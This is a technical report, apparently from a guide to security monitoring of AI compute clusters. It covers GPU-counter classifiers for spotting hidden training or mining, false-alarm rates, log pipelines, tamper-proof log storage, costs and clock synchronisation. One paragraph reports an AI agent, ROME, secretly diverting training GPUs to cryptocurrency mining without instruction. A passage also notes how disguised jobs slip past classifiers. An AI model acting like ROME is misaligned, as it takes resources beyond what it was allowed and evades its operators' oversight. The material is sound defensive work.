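Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the GPUs compute the model's output (the forward pass), calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass) and update the weights. Inference (running a finished model) needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Power draw dips briefly during the weight update, because the update's speed depends mostly on the GPU's memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found this dip to be the clearest sign of training.

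| Kind of work | GPU power | GPU memory | Traffic between nodes | Files and outside traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | High, with a dip at each update | Weights, optimizer values and data | Heavy, repeats with each step | Steady data reads, regular checkpoint writes |
| Inference or evaluation | Usually lower, rises and falls with requests | Weights and text in progress | Little, if the model fits on one node | One read of the weights at the start |
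| Mining | Steady | Nearly constant | Almost none | Almost no files, a small constant connection to the outside |
| Scientific codes | Depends on the code | Depends on the code | Often regular | Periodic writes of results |
| Example job | Idle | Almost empty | Almost none | 2 TB read, 2 TB sent outside |

Scientific codes are hard to summarize with a single resource profile. *Minos* (2026) covers codes for hydrodynamics, molecular dynamics and particle physics, some of which make heavy use of the GPU's memory bandwidth and others of its arithmetic units. Reinforcement learning is also hard to summarize, because one job may alternate between generating text and training on it.

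### Identifying the program

The most direct check is whether a job runs the software its owner says it runs. A program's name isn't enough to tell, so SIREN, the tool Jakobsche and colleagues used to record process starts on LUMI, also fingerprints the programs.

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when one byte of a file changes, so it can match only exact copies. SIREN uses fuzzy hashing, which divides a file at points that depend on its content, hashes each piece and joins the results. Two versions of a program have similar fingerprints, and comparing them gives a similarity score from 0 to 100. SIREN separately fingerprints the program file, its readable text, its function names, and the lists of libraries, compilers and software modules.

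In the LUMI trial, one program's name and path did not show what it was, but it matched one copy of ICON, a climate and weather model, with a score of 100 on all six fingerprints. Against some other copies of ICON, its program file scored 0 but its function names scored 82, so comparing whole files alone would not have linked it to those copies.

The trial also shows why the appearance of a program that nobody has run before is a weak reason for an alert. One user ran 175 different builds of ICON in 64 jobs. Scripts vary even more, and most AI work runs as Python scripts. In 30 jobs that used Python 3.10, SIREN found 27 different scripts. An alert for programs that resemble nothing the cluster has run before should fire much less often than an alert for every new file.

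SIREN doesn't yet work inside containers, which many AI jobs use. For these jobs, the operator can log the container image's digest when the job starts, which is a cryptographic hash of the image's contents. The digest doesn't cover programs that a user installs after the container starts, but the kernel's process events do.

### Classifying counter readings

A classifier can also infer the kind of work from the GPU's counters alone. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), a collection of monitoring logs from a shared research cluster, suggests that such methods might expose cryptocurrency mining and password cracking. The first labelled jobs from that cluster included neither. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues set the task of telling 26 types of neural network apart while they trained.

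One study used 60 seconds of readings from each GPU, with 540 samples from each of seven sensors, and reduced these 3,780 numbers to 28 that describe how the sensor readings vary together. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, identified the type of model being trained 93 percent of the time when the readings came from the middle of a job. Accuracy was 82 percent with readings from the first minute, perhaps because jobs start by loading data regardless of the model. The 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 GPU recordings, so if recordings from the same job were in both the training data and the test data, these figures are too high.

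Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that detects whether a GPU is training a model or doing something else. It reads nine of the driver's counters once a second and splits the readings into 30-second windows. For each window it calculates features such as average power, regularity and the link between power and memory use, and a random forest uses these to estimate the probability that the GPU is training. The classifier recognized 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other activity as training.

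Those rates are per window, and an hour-long job contains 120 windows. If the errors were independent, a harmless hour-long job would have a 98 percent chance of at least one false flag. An alert should therefore depend on the share of a job's windows that the classifier flags.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables, so no software on the server could alter the readings. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other programs for five seconds at a time, at 10 million samples a second. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on models it hadn't been trained on, and it did almost as well with 1/256 of the samples. Even at that lower rate, probes on the example cluster's 8,192 GPUs would produce about 55 TB a day at 2 bytes per sample, so a site would have to classify the readings at the probe and keep only the results.

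The newest of these experiments was designed to recognize attacks. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) recorded 20 metrics ten times a second on an NVIDIA L40S, for 300 seconds in each of six conditions: idle, training, inference, mining, repeated copying from GPU to CPU memory, and a RowHammer-type memory attack. Training drew 349 watts, the memory attack 237 and mining 87. Copying drew 34 watts, less than the 45 watts of an idle GPU. Benda and colleagues conclude that all six conditions can be told apart by their averages, but they don't report a classifier's accuracy.

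| Study | GPUs | Data | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | V100 | 3,430 jobs | 26 types of neural network | 93.0% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVIDIA models | 1,404 runs | Training or not | 98.2% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 recordings | Training, inference, non-AI | 97% |
| Benda and colleagues | L40S | 300 seconds per condition | Six conditions | None reported |

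### From a laboratory GPU to a production cluster

The L40S results are weak evidence about real attacks because the workloads were stand-ins. The "training" job repeated a matrix multiplication, and the "miner" ran the same multiplication with different scheduling. The driver reported zero utilization for that miner, whereas real mining software normally keeps a GPU busy because its earnings depend on it. The copying test also looks doubtful. Its program repeatedly copied a 1 GB block, but the driver reported only 603 KB a second. At that speed, less than a fifth of one block would have moved in 300 seconds, so either the counter missed nearly all the traffic or the copying barely ran.

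Even a careful test on one GPU doesn't show how well a classifier will work on other hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on a single consumer GPU, it was often right less than half the time on data-center GPUs. When they trained it on eight GPU models, it was more than 99 percent accurate on the ninth. An operator with several generations of hardware should therefore collect examples from all of them.

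Production clusters also mix jobs. Benda and colleagues found in earlier runs that a supposedly idle GPU showed 99 percent utilization because another user's job was running on it. They solved this by reserving the GPU, but a security team can't reserve GPUs for every user. The experiments are also small. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine. Some of Tang and colleagues' jobs ran on several servers, but their cluster had only 448 GPUs, compared with 8,192 in the example cluster.

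The most important unknown is the false-alarm rate, because three or six neatly defined classes don't represent the range of work 300 people do. The easiest way to estimate it is to run the classifier on live data for a month without sending its alerts to anyone, then count them.

### Scoring a job against earlier ones

A team can avoid classes altogether and ask how far a job departs from the past jobs of the same user or project. For each feature, such as average GPU activity or bytes sent outside, the score is

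(value − median of past jobs) / (1.48 × median distance from that median)

The medians keep a few unusual old jobs from distorting the comparison, and the factor 1.48 makes the typical distance comparable to a standard deviation. If GPU activity in res117's earlier evaluations had a median of 60 percent and a typical distance of 10 points, the example job's zero activity scores about −4. Nearly all the earlier jobs sent no outside traffic, so the divisor for that measure is zero and the formula fails. A minimum divisor of 1 GB fixes this and gives the example job's 2 TB a score of 2,000. New users have no history, so the team has to compare their jobs with their project's.

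The best recent test of this approach looks for faults, so its results don't show how well it would detect attackers. Kadel, Li and Chen (2026), in *INSIGHT-HPC*, used 79 days of data from a university cluster with 118 compute nodes, during which users ran 13,266 Slurm jobs. Their system works in four stages:

1. It compares each node with the node's own history.
2. It compares the node with similar workloads and with other nodes that run the same job.
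3. It checks whether the readings make physical sense, for example whether the power draw fits the load.
4. A trained model combines the evidence into alerts.

Job context removes many false alarms. In one case, a new job raised a GPU node's power from 690 watts to bursts of about 915 watts, and the first stage of the detection system flagged it. The second stage classified the behavior as normal for that kind of work, and the third detected nothing physically odd, so the system sent no alert. The complete system had a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 82 percent, compared with 39 percent and 96 percent for the first stage alone.

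The second stage's comparison between nodes also looks useful for security. In a training job on 1,024 nodes, a node doing work outside the job as well should differ from the other 1,023. Finding the smallest difference the method can detect would take a separate test.

The 91 percent of alerts that were correct depends on how common faults were in the test. The 12-day test period contained 169 faults, 140 of which Kadel and colleagues had injected into the data. Their figures imply roughly 14 false alerts in those 12 days. With only the 29 faults that the operators had recorded, and the same detection rate, about 64 percent of the alerts would have been correct. Malicious jobs are far rarer than faults, so a detector with the same error rates would have a still lower share of correct alerts when looking for them.

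### Why a good classifier produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs a day, somewhat more than the example cluster, and one malicious job appears every 100 days. A classifier that catches 95 percent of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms a day. Over 100 days, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones, or roughly one true alert in every 10,500. At ten minutes per alert, analysts would spend almost 17 hours a day reviewing them.

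The chance that a given alert is real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of jobs that are malicious, the base rate. Here b is one in a million and the result is 0.0095 percent. Raising detection to 100 percent would only improve the ratio to one in 10,000, so the false-alarm rate matters far more.

For half the alerts to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless job in a million. If a classifier raises no false alarms in n harmless jobs, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To confirm a rate of one in a million, the team would need to test 3 million harmless jobs without a false alarm, which is 300 days of jobs on this cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's data contain 537 runs that weren't training, so even a perfect score on those runs could have shown only that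 the rate was below 0.6 percent.

### Adding a second condition

Requiring a second piece of evidence reduces false alarms with less effort than improving the classifier. The table uses assumed rates of 500 harmless jobs a day that run a program file new to their project, and 100 that run a program unlike any other on the cluster. The figure of two unapproved reads a day comes from the earlier estimate of 14 whole-model reads a day, of which 90 percent had an approved request, scaled up to 10,000 jobs.

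| The classifier flags the job, and | Harmless jobs a day that meet the condition | False alarms | False alarms per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second condition | 10,000 | 100 a day | 10,500 |
| The program file is new to the project | 500 | 5 a day | 530 |
| The program resembles nothing known | 100 | 1 a day | 105 |
| The job read the whole model without approval | 2 | 1 in 50 days | 2 |

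These numbers assume that the malicious job meets the condition. The example job read the weights without approval, but it ran Python and a standard file-transfer program, so the condition about unknown programs would have filtered it out.

The estimates are also based on the optimistic assumption that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the condition. Converting a model to another format, for example, reads all the weights and leaves the GPUs idle, so it looks odd on both counts. If the classifier flags half of the unapproved reads, the last row rises to one false alarm a day, or about 105 for every true alert.

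With only two unapproved reads a day, an analyst can check both, and the classifier adds little. It is more useful against misuse that doesn't access the weights, mainly cryptocurrency mining, where an unexpected external connection is a better second condition.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an AI agent called ROME that diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining during training, without any instruction to do so. The team training it, which was affiliated with Alibaba, was alerted by Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not by the training curves. The firewall had reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a wrong firewall setting or an intruder. The firewall's record wasn't enough to explain the traffic, so they matched its timestamps with system telemetry and training records, and found that the traffic coincided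 with episodes in which the agent ran code. The case became widely known in March 2026 through Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

### Drift and the shortage of labelled attacks

A classifier's errors change as the cluster changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in the incoming data or in the relationship between the data and the label. On a training cluster, a new framework version might keep the GPUs busier, which changes the data. A new training method might give training jobs the resource use that the classifier learned to label as inference, which changes the relationship.

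Kadel and colleagues encountered drift when the normal inlet air temperature at one node shifted after a maintenance shutdown. They tag each reading with its operating period and average only within a period. A security team can do the same by using its change tickets to start a new period whenever a framework, driver or model changes. Alerts will be less reliable for the first days of each period, because there is little history to compare with.

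When a detection system is retrained on recent data, misuse that continues for weeks becomes part of its baseline for normal activity. Kadel and colleagues remove the most unusual readings before training, which helps with short events. For long events, it helps to keep an older baseline unchanged and compare current jobs with both the older and retrained baselines once a month.

Labelled attacks are scarce. Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs include 36 of mining, all of them staged, and none of the studies here contains a recorded theft of weights. A team can make its own examples by getting approval to copy dummy weights or run a miner on a reserved node, then labelling the records. Even if the system detects all of 20 staged jobs, the team can be 95 percent sure only that it detects at least 86 percent of jobs like those. Real attackers may also behave differently from colleagues following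 a script.

### Disguised jobs

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on jobs they had deliberately disguised as other work. It caught nearly all of some unfamiliar kinds but fewer than half of the hardest kind. A job's resource use can therefore support a suspicion, but an ordinary pattern shouldn't clear a job that looks suspicious in other records. Disguising a job's GPU activity doesn't change how much data a storage server delivers, how much crosses the external line, or whether the job was approved.

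The counters can also be false, and comparing them with the management controller's power reading can reveal this. Kadel and colleagues check the controllers too, by comparing the sum of their readings in each rack with the rack's power meter.

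## Shipping, sizing and paying for the log store

The records described so far help an investigation only if they reach a store that the security team can search and a suspect can't edit. Most of them are written on machines that can crash, reboot or be taken over by an intruder.

### From the node to the store

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, collects logs from several supercomputers. The largest, Aurora, has 10,624 compute nodes, none with persistent storage. Lenard, Pershey and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting, Processing, Storing data from HPCM systems*, describe the path of a record:

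1. A program on the compute node writes a line to a log file. A small collector program called Filebeat reads the new line and sends it on.
2. The line goes to a queue on Aurora's own management servers. A queue keeps messages in order for a set time, so the sender and the reader can work at different speeds. Argonne uses Kafka for this.
3. Two servers copy Aurora's messages to a central queue for the whole facility.
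4. Databases read from the central queue, each at its own pace.

A line takes five minutes on average to get from the node to the merged table that staff search. In the example case, the process event that shows the file transfer, from 02:12:30, would be searchable at about 02:17:30, when the copy was nearly a fifth complete. Urgent alert rules should therefore read the queue directly. *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics*, by Shin, Osborne and colleagues, describes a similar approach at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where an in-house tool called Copacetic reads real-time events and warns administrators about certain combinations of network availability, system state and user behavior.

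The queue also lets the team decide where each log goes. In *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, cybersecurity agencies from several countries "strongly discourage" using a SIEM as the central store for all logs. They recommend sending it selected logs and adding sources gradually.

### When a stage fails

Assume that each node in the example cluster writes 100 log events a second at 500 bytes each, or 50 KB a second.

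| What fails | What the team loses | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A node | Lines still in its memory | Sending every second, and recording the node's console through the management controller |
| The collector program | Nothing at first, if the log files are on disk | An alert on silence and an automatic restart |
| The network or the queue | Nothing until the node's buffer is full | A larger buffer |
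| The SIEM | Nothing until the queue deletes messages that the SIEM hasn't read | An alert on the backlog |

Diskless nodes lose records first because they buffer them in memory. Operators keep that buffer small to leave room for jobs, and a reboot empties it. A 256 MB buffer lasts 85 minutes at the assumed rate, while 100 GB on a local SSD lasts 23 days and survives a reboot. GPU servers often have a terabyte or more of memory, so a diskless node can probably spare 10 GB, enough for more than two days.

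The link also needs spare capacity to catch up after an outage. After a one-hour outage, the 1,024 nodes hold 184 GB of unsent records, and new ones keep arriving at 0.4 Gbit/s. A 1 Gbit/s link clears the backlog in 42 minutes, while a 0.5 Gbit/s link, which is enough on a normal day, takes four and a half hours.

Guo and colleagues warn in the draft overlay that log volumes can grow suddenly and that an overflowing log system can cause further failures. Argonne's first central queue ran on virtual machines, which couldn't handle the volume once Aurora came online. The queue now runs on five physical servers and keeps three copies of each message, so two servers can fail at once. Oak Ridge keeps its largest raw streams in the queue for three days. For the example cluster, three days of host logs take up 13 TB, or 40 TB with three copies, which is enough to cover a SIEM failure over a weekend.

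A slow stage in the logging pipeline can also make the message rate look lower than it is. *From 100k/s To 2 million/s* (Deng, 2023) describes a monitoring system at NERSC, a US computing center in California, that carried fewer than 100,000 messages a second. After the team enlarged the log forwarder and the queue, the rate passed one million. New nodes may explain part of the increase, but the old pipeline had probably delayed or dropped a lot of messages. A team that sizes its log store from such a pipeline will buy far too little capacity.

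### Finding a source that has gone silent

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a test record that every machine writes once a minute. At 200 bytes each, heartbeats from the cluster's 1,084 machines add 312 MB a day.

The heartbeat has to start where the real records start. If the collector program generates it, the heartbeat keeps arriving after someone stops the kernel's audit system, because the collector is still running. A scheduled command that triggers an audit rule tests the whole path, as the test file on Lustre does for the changelog. This query lists the sources that have been silent for too long:

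```sql
SELECT s.host, s.source, MAX(r.received_at) AS last_seen
FROM expected_sources s
LEFT JOIN records r ON r.host = s.host AND r.source = s.source
GROUP BY s.host, s.source, s.max_gap
HAVING MAX(r.received_at) IS NULL
    OR MAX(r.received_at) < CURRENT_TIMESTAMP - s.max_gap;
```

The `expected_sources` table should come from the scheduler's node list and the hardware inventory. If the team builds the table from received logs, any node that has never sent a log will be missing. The query uses the time of arrival because a node's own clock may be wrong.

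With five node failures a day and perhaps six sources per node, the query lists about 30 silent sources a day. Grouping them by node leaves five alerts, most of which match a hardware ticket.

A source can also lose some records while it keeps sending others. If the collector numbers its records, a gap in the numbers shows the loss. The numbers also help to remove duplicates, which appear when a collector resends a batch because the confirmation got lost. The kernel can also drop records before the collector reads them, when its audit queue overflows. `auditctl -s` prints the number lost, which the team can collect as a metric.

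### Protecting the store from the administrators it records

An administrator under investigation may have root on every machine a record passes through, so the log store needs its own accounts, which no cluster administrator holds. Each node's collector should have a credential that can only add records under that node's name. An intruder with root on the node can steal the credential and add false records, but can't delete records already sent.

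Copying logs to a second system doesn't protect them from deletion if the deletions are copied too. Lenard and colleagues found that the queues supplied with Argonne's supercomputers have no access lists, and that changing or deleting a stream on one of them would also change the central queue. Argonne's staff therefore create the central queue's streams by hand and control access to each one separately.

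Write-once storage, such as Amazon S3 with Object Lock, blocks changes and deletions until a set date. In Object Lock's strict mode, even the account's top administrator can't shorten the period, while the looser mode lets people with a special permission do so. The strict mode also blocks justified deletions, so a password that ends up in a log stays there until the date passes. The team should therefore filter out secrets before logs are stored and test the settings with a short period first.

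The team can also store a cryptographic hash of each log file and recompute it later to find changes. However, someone who can rewrite a file can often rewrite its hash too. Chained hashes reduce what the team has to protect. The collector groups the records into batches b₁, b₂ and so on, and calculates for each batch

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ bᵢ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the previous hash and the new batch are joined. Each hash depends on all earlier batches, so changing one batch changes every hash after it. With one batch a minute, a day's chain takes 46 KB. If the system emails the latest hash to the legal department every hour, a cluster administrator can't alter that copy.

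If a storage administrator deletes the changelog lines from 02:09 on Tuesday and the team later recomputes the hash chain, the 02:00 hash still matches the legal department's copy but the 03:00 hash doesn't. The team then knows which hour of logs was altered, but needs a second copy of the logs to recover the lines.

Chained hashes don't detect records that an intruder falsified before they entered the chain. Until a hash leaves the system, someone who controls the collector can rebuild the chain, so emailing the hash hourly leaves up to an hour of records unprotected. Sending it every minute reduces that to at most a minute and costs almost nothing.

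### The volume, line by line

The table adds up the records from earlier sections and the compute nodes' ordinary system logs. Metrics take 2 bytes per sample, which is typical of a compressed time-series database such as Prometheus.

| Record | Assumption | Per day | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs of compute nodes | 1,024 nodes, 100 events a second, 500 bytes | 4,424 GB | 805 TB |
| Process starts by AI agents | 900 agents, 5,000 each, 2 KB | 9 GB | 1.6 TB |
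| GPU metrics | 8,192 GPUs, 50 fields, every 10 seconds | 7 GB | 1.3 TB |
| Other process starts | 1.5 million at 2 KB | 3 GB | 0.5 TB |
| Fabric port counters | 8,192 ports, 20 counters, every 30 seconds | 0.9 GB | 0.2 TB |
| Flow records on the external line | 100 a second, 100 bytes | 0.9 GB | 0.2 TB |
| Bytes per job on the storage servers | 20 servers, 300 running jobs, 100 bytes a minute | 0.9 GB | 0.2 TB |
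| Administrators' session recordings | 80 hours | 0.3 GB | 0.05 TB |
| Slurm accounting and scripts | 7,200 jobs | 0.1 GB | 0.02 TB |
| Checkpoint opens and logins | 370,000 opens, 3,000 sessions | 0.06 GB | 0.01 TB |

The system logs make up 99.5 percent of the volume. Everything else comes to about 22 GB a day and includes nearly all the evidence in the example case.

The 3.5 billion GPU samples a day take up little storage. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) reports 800 GB a year for Argonne's Polaris supercomputer, which has 2,240 GPUs sampled every five seconds. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would produce 8 GB a day. Its GPUs have about 410,000 separate metrics, which isn't an unusual number either, since *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports up to 8 million at German computing centers.

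Published rates for system logs vary far more:

| Source | Published rate | Scaled to 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, system logs and events | 8.64 GB a day, more than 9,000 nodes | 1 GB a day |
| Lenard and colleagues, metrics and logs from Aurora | About 1 Gbit/s, 10,624 nodes | 1 TB a day |
| Assumption for the example cluster | 100 events a second per node | 4.4 TB a day |
| Deng, mostly system logs | Over 1 million messages a second, about 4,600 nodes | 9.5 TB a day, at 500 bytes a message |

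The highest figure is almost 10,000 times the lowest. The sites don't count the same things, and Oak Ridge's figure is exactly 100 KB a second, so it's probably a rounded estimate. Logging settings could also explain much of the difference, since one network driver left in debug mode can write more logs than the rest of the node. An operator should measure its log volume over an ordinary week before buying storage.

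At Oak Ridge, the largest stream comes from the storage system, which produces 3.3 TB of the 4.2 to 4.5 TB that the lab collects each day. The volume of system logs there is negligible. A security team rarely needs that much storage data. In the example cluster, records of file opens and bytes per job take up less than 1 GB a day.

### Three designs and their prices

Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, costs $4.30 per GB in the East US region, or $296 a day with a commitment to 100 GB a day, according to the security company UnderDefense (2026). Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sentinel Pricing Explained* (2026) gives the same basic price, and $5.59 for West US. Microsoft advertises savings of up to 52 percent for commitments between 100 and 50,000 GB a day.

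A SIEM charges by the volume of text it receives, so metrics cost more there than their compressed size suggests. If each GPU sends a 1 KB record with all 50 fields every ten seconds, GPU metrics grow from 7 GB to 71 GB a day. The port counters grow to about 9 GB, and the total comes to about 4,500 GB a day.

The calculation assumes that object storage costs $23 per TB a month, close to what large cloud providers have long charged for their standard class. It also assumes that log text compresses to a tenth of its size, which reduces six months of records to 82 TB.

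| Design | What goes where | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the SIEM | 4,500 GB a day | $7.1 million, or $3.4 to $4.9 million with a commitment |
| Everything in object storage | 82 TB compressed | $23,000 |
| Split by value | 60 GB a day in the SIEM, all system logs in object storage, metrics in Prometheus | $116,000 |

The SIEM figure excludes long retention, since Microsoft charges separately for anything older than 90 days. The object-storage figure excludes the cost of searches. Slow searches are that design's main weakness, and a program that reads 1 GB a second needs 23 hours to scan 82 TB. Sorting the files by day and node makes it practical to check one node on one night, but object storage alone doesn't raise alerts.

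In the split design, the SIEM receives the 14 GB a day of logs and audit records from the table, plus the most useful 1 percent of the system logs, such as login messages and fault codes. Analysts can search these records immediately, but must retrieve the rest from the archive first. UnderDefense also lists a cheaper Sentinel tier from $0.05 per GB. Sending the system logs there instead of to object storage would cost about $81,000 a year before storage and searches, and would keep all the records in one product.

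The better design depends almost entirely on the rate of system logs. At Oak Ridge's rate, all the records would total 95 GB a day, and the $296 commitment would cover them for $108,000 a year. The split would then save less than $90,000 a year, which some teams would willingly pay to avoid running two stores. At NERSC's rate, the full SIEM design would cost about $15 million a year using the basic price.

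Staffing is also a cost. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California funds its center-wide monitoring with about one to two full-time positions a year. At US salaries, those positions probably cost more than storage for the split design.

Retention can follow the same split. Guo and colleagues encourage sites to set retention periods based on how sensitive and useful the records are. Oak Ridge keeps its largest raw streams for a week in a searchable database, for five years in object storage, and permanently on tape. A later section covers the legal minimum periods.

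### What each cut would have hidden

The table shows common ways to reduce volume, and how each would have affected the example case.

| Cut | Saving | Effect in the example case |
|---|---|---|
| Merge identical lines from a parallel job | Over 99 percent of those lines, for a job on all nodes | None, because the job ran on one node |
| Replace GPU samples with one summary per job | 94 percent on Polaris | The idle GPUs still show, but not the time at which anything happened |
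| Keep only hourly averages of GPU activity | Over 99 percent | Hides the idle GPUs |
| Keep 1 in 10 log events at random | 90 percent | Probably hides the login, the submission and the transfer program |
| Keep 1 in 10 file opens at random | 90 percent | Stops the whole-model test from firing |

Merging duplicates is the safest way to reduce log volume. When a job on all 1,024 nodes prints the same line, the store can keep one copy with a list of the nodes. Argonne stores events this way, using one bit per node. For the example cluster, the list takes 128 bytes, so 512 KB of repeated lines shrink to less than 1 KB. The filter has to compare the user, path and command exactly. If it ignores the user name, it could merge an intruder's line with a thousand harmless ones.

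**Downsampling metrics.** The example job left its GPUs idle for 35 minutes of the hour between 02:00 and 03:00. If other jobs kept them 90 percent busy for the remaining 25 minutes, the hourly average is an ordinary-looking 37 percent. Shorter windows help, as does keeping more statistics than the average. *Literature study on Operational Data Analytics frameworks in large-scale computing infrastructures* (Suman, Chu and Iosup, 2026) describes how Oak Ridge reduced the 460,000 readings a second from its earlier supercomputer, Summit, to summary statistics for each 10-second window. Windows that start and end with each job work even better for security. Cumulative byte counters lose less when downsampled, and even one reading a day still shows the 2 TB that left node0713.

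**Sampling events.** Random sampling does the most damage to evidence that consists of single records. If the team keeps 1 event in 10, the SSH login at 01:52:06, the job submission and the start of the transfer program each have a 10 percent chance of surviving, and the chance that all three survive is one in a thousand. Repeated events are more likely to leave some trace, since about 40 of the job's 400 file opens would remain. But 40 files of 5 GB total 200 GB, or 10 percent of the model, so the test for whole-model reads, which fires at 50 percent, would miss them. The team could multiply the count by ten, but then a job that opened 20 files might appear to have opened anywhere from none to 50.

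The team should therefore never sample these records:

- logins, changes of privilege and administrators' commands
- job submissions and accounting records
- process starts
- opens of weight files and the bytes each job read
- flow records on the external line (random packet samples are acceptable only inside the fabric)
- changes to the logging itself

They all fit within the 14 GB a day, which costs about $60 a day in Sentinel, so sampling them would save little. The system logs are a better place to cut, because repeated status messages and debug output make up most of their volume.

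**Collecting more detail after an alert.** A cluster can collect little by default and more after an alert, for example by sampling one node's GPUs every second and logging each of its outside connections. The added detail covers only what happens after the alert. In the example case, the external-traffic alert arrives at 02:14:20, when the job has already finished reading the weights, so the added logging would miss the read.

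A rolling buffer on each node can hold the last hour of full system logs, which takes 180 MB at the assumed rate. When an alert fires, the collector fetches that hour before newer lines overwrite it. Someone with root on the node could alter the buffer, so it can only supplement the records that the node has already sent. The operator should also limit how many nodes can switch to more detailed logging at once, because one false alarm across the whole cluster could otherwise flood the queue.

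### What monitoring costs the cluster

In tests, the GPU monitors described earlier used less than 1 percent of one CPU core, but the tests didn't cover a full set of security agents running on a thousand nodes, where short interruptions can slow the whole job. Suppose an agent on each node wakes every 10 seconds and delays the node by 10 milliseconds. Each node loses only 0.1 percent of its time. But if training steps take one second and the agents wake at random moments, some node is late in nearly every step. All nodes wait for the slowest, so the job loses about 1 percent of its time.

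The actual loss is often smaller because the GPUs can continue with queued work while the CPU is busy. Still, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, losing 1 percent of 8,192 GPUs costs $1.4 million a year, or 12 times the cost of the split log store. Reserving a CPU core for the agents avoids most of the interruptions. Waking all agents at once also helps, because only one step in ten is then late. The agents should still stagger when they send data, so that it doesn't all reach the collector at the same time.

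An operator can measure the slowdown on a live training run by switching the agents on and off every ten minutes and comparing the step times. If the ten-minute averages vary by 1 percent anyway, it takes about 64 periods with the agents on and 64 with them off, or 21 hours in total, to detect a slowdown of half a percent reliably. The security team has to agree to the gaps in logging, and essential events such as logins should be recorded throughout.

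Monitoring can also overload the services that all nodes share. On 11 December 2024, a new telemetry service took down ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Sora for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the company had deployed the service to collect detailed metrics from its Kubernetes control planes. The service's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API servers, and each request used more resources in larger clusters.

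When every node sends requests that each take work proportional to the size of the cluster, the total load grows with the square of the number of nodes. Moving from a 64-node test cluster to 1,024 nodes means 16 times as many requests, each taking 16 times as much work, or 256 times the load. OpenAI's test on a staging cluster found no problem, and before the rollout its engineers checked the telemetry service's CPU and memory use but not the load it put on the API servers.

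Programs already running on the nodes could in principle continue without the control plane, but they relied on it for DNS, which translates names into network addresses. Stored DNS answers kept services working at first, but services began to fail as those answers expired over the next 20 minutes. The delay allowed the rollout to continue before anyone understood the full scope of the problem. Engineers identified the cause within minutes of the first customer problems, but the overloaded API servers kept them from removing the service. They had to shrink clusters, block requests and add API servers to regain access.

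The same mistake is possible on a Slurm cluster. If each node's collector looked up the user's name for every log line, the example cluster's identity service would receive about 100,000 requests a second. The operator can make the rollout safer by starting with one node, expanding to ten, then 100, then all 1,024, and measuring the load on the scheduler, the identity service, DNS and the storage metadata servers at each step. The pause between steps should be longer than the time cached answers stay valid. The operator also needs a way to remove the agent when the control plane is down, such as a login through the management controllers, and should test it before the rollout begins.

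## Synchronizing clocks and building one timeline

With all the records in one store, an analyst can sort them by time. But each timestamp comes from the clock of the machine that wrote it, and the example cluster has 1,084 servers, plus switches and staff laptops, each with its own clock.

### Why clocks drift and how machines correct them

A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. No crystal vibrates at exactly its rated speed, and temperature also changes the speed. An error of 20 parts per million adds up to about 1.7 seconds a day. Some crystals are worse, and Facebook, now Meta, mentions errors of whole seconds a day in *Building a more accurate time service at Facebook scale*.

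Most servers correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The client notes the time t₁ when it sends a request to a time server. The server notes when the request arrives (t₂) and when its reply leaves (t₃), and the client notes when the reply arrives (t₄). The client then calculates how far its clock is behind:

offset = (t₂ − t₁ + t₃ − t₄) / 2

Suppose the client's clock is 300 microseconds slow, each trip takes 40 microseconds and the server takes 20 to answer. If t₁ is 0, then t₂ is 340, t₃ is 360 and t₄ is 100, and the formula gives 300. If the reply waits an extra 60 microseconds in a switch, t₄ becomes 160 and the formula gives 270. The error is half the extra delay, because NTP assumes both trips take equally long.

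The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) removes much of the error in synchronizing clocks over a network. The network card timestamps each packet in hardware, so operating system delays no longer affect the measurement, and switches that act as "transparent clocks" record how long they held the packet. Meta (2022) describes the gain in precision as a move from milliseconds to nanoseconds.

*Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (Elbakoury and Sharma, 2026) puts PTP's median error within a cluster at 50 to 100 nanoseconds. *Firefly* (Dalal and Li, 2026) describes a Google system that synchronizes the clocks on network cards even more closely.

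| Source | Method | Clock error |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | NTP with the older program ntpd | Up to 10 milliseconds |
| Facebook | NTP with the newer program chrony | Within 0.2 milliseconds |
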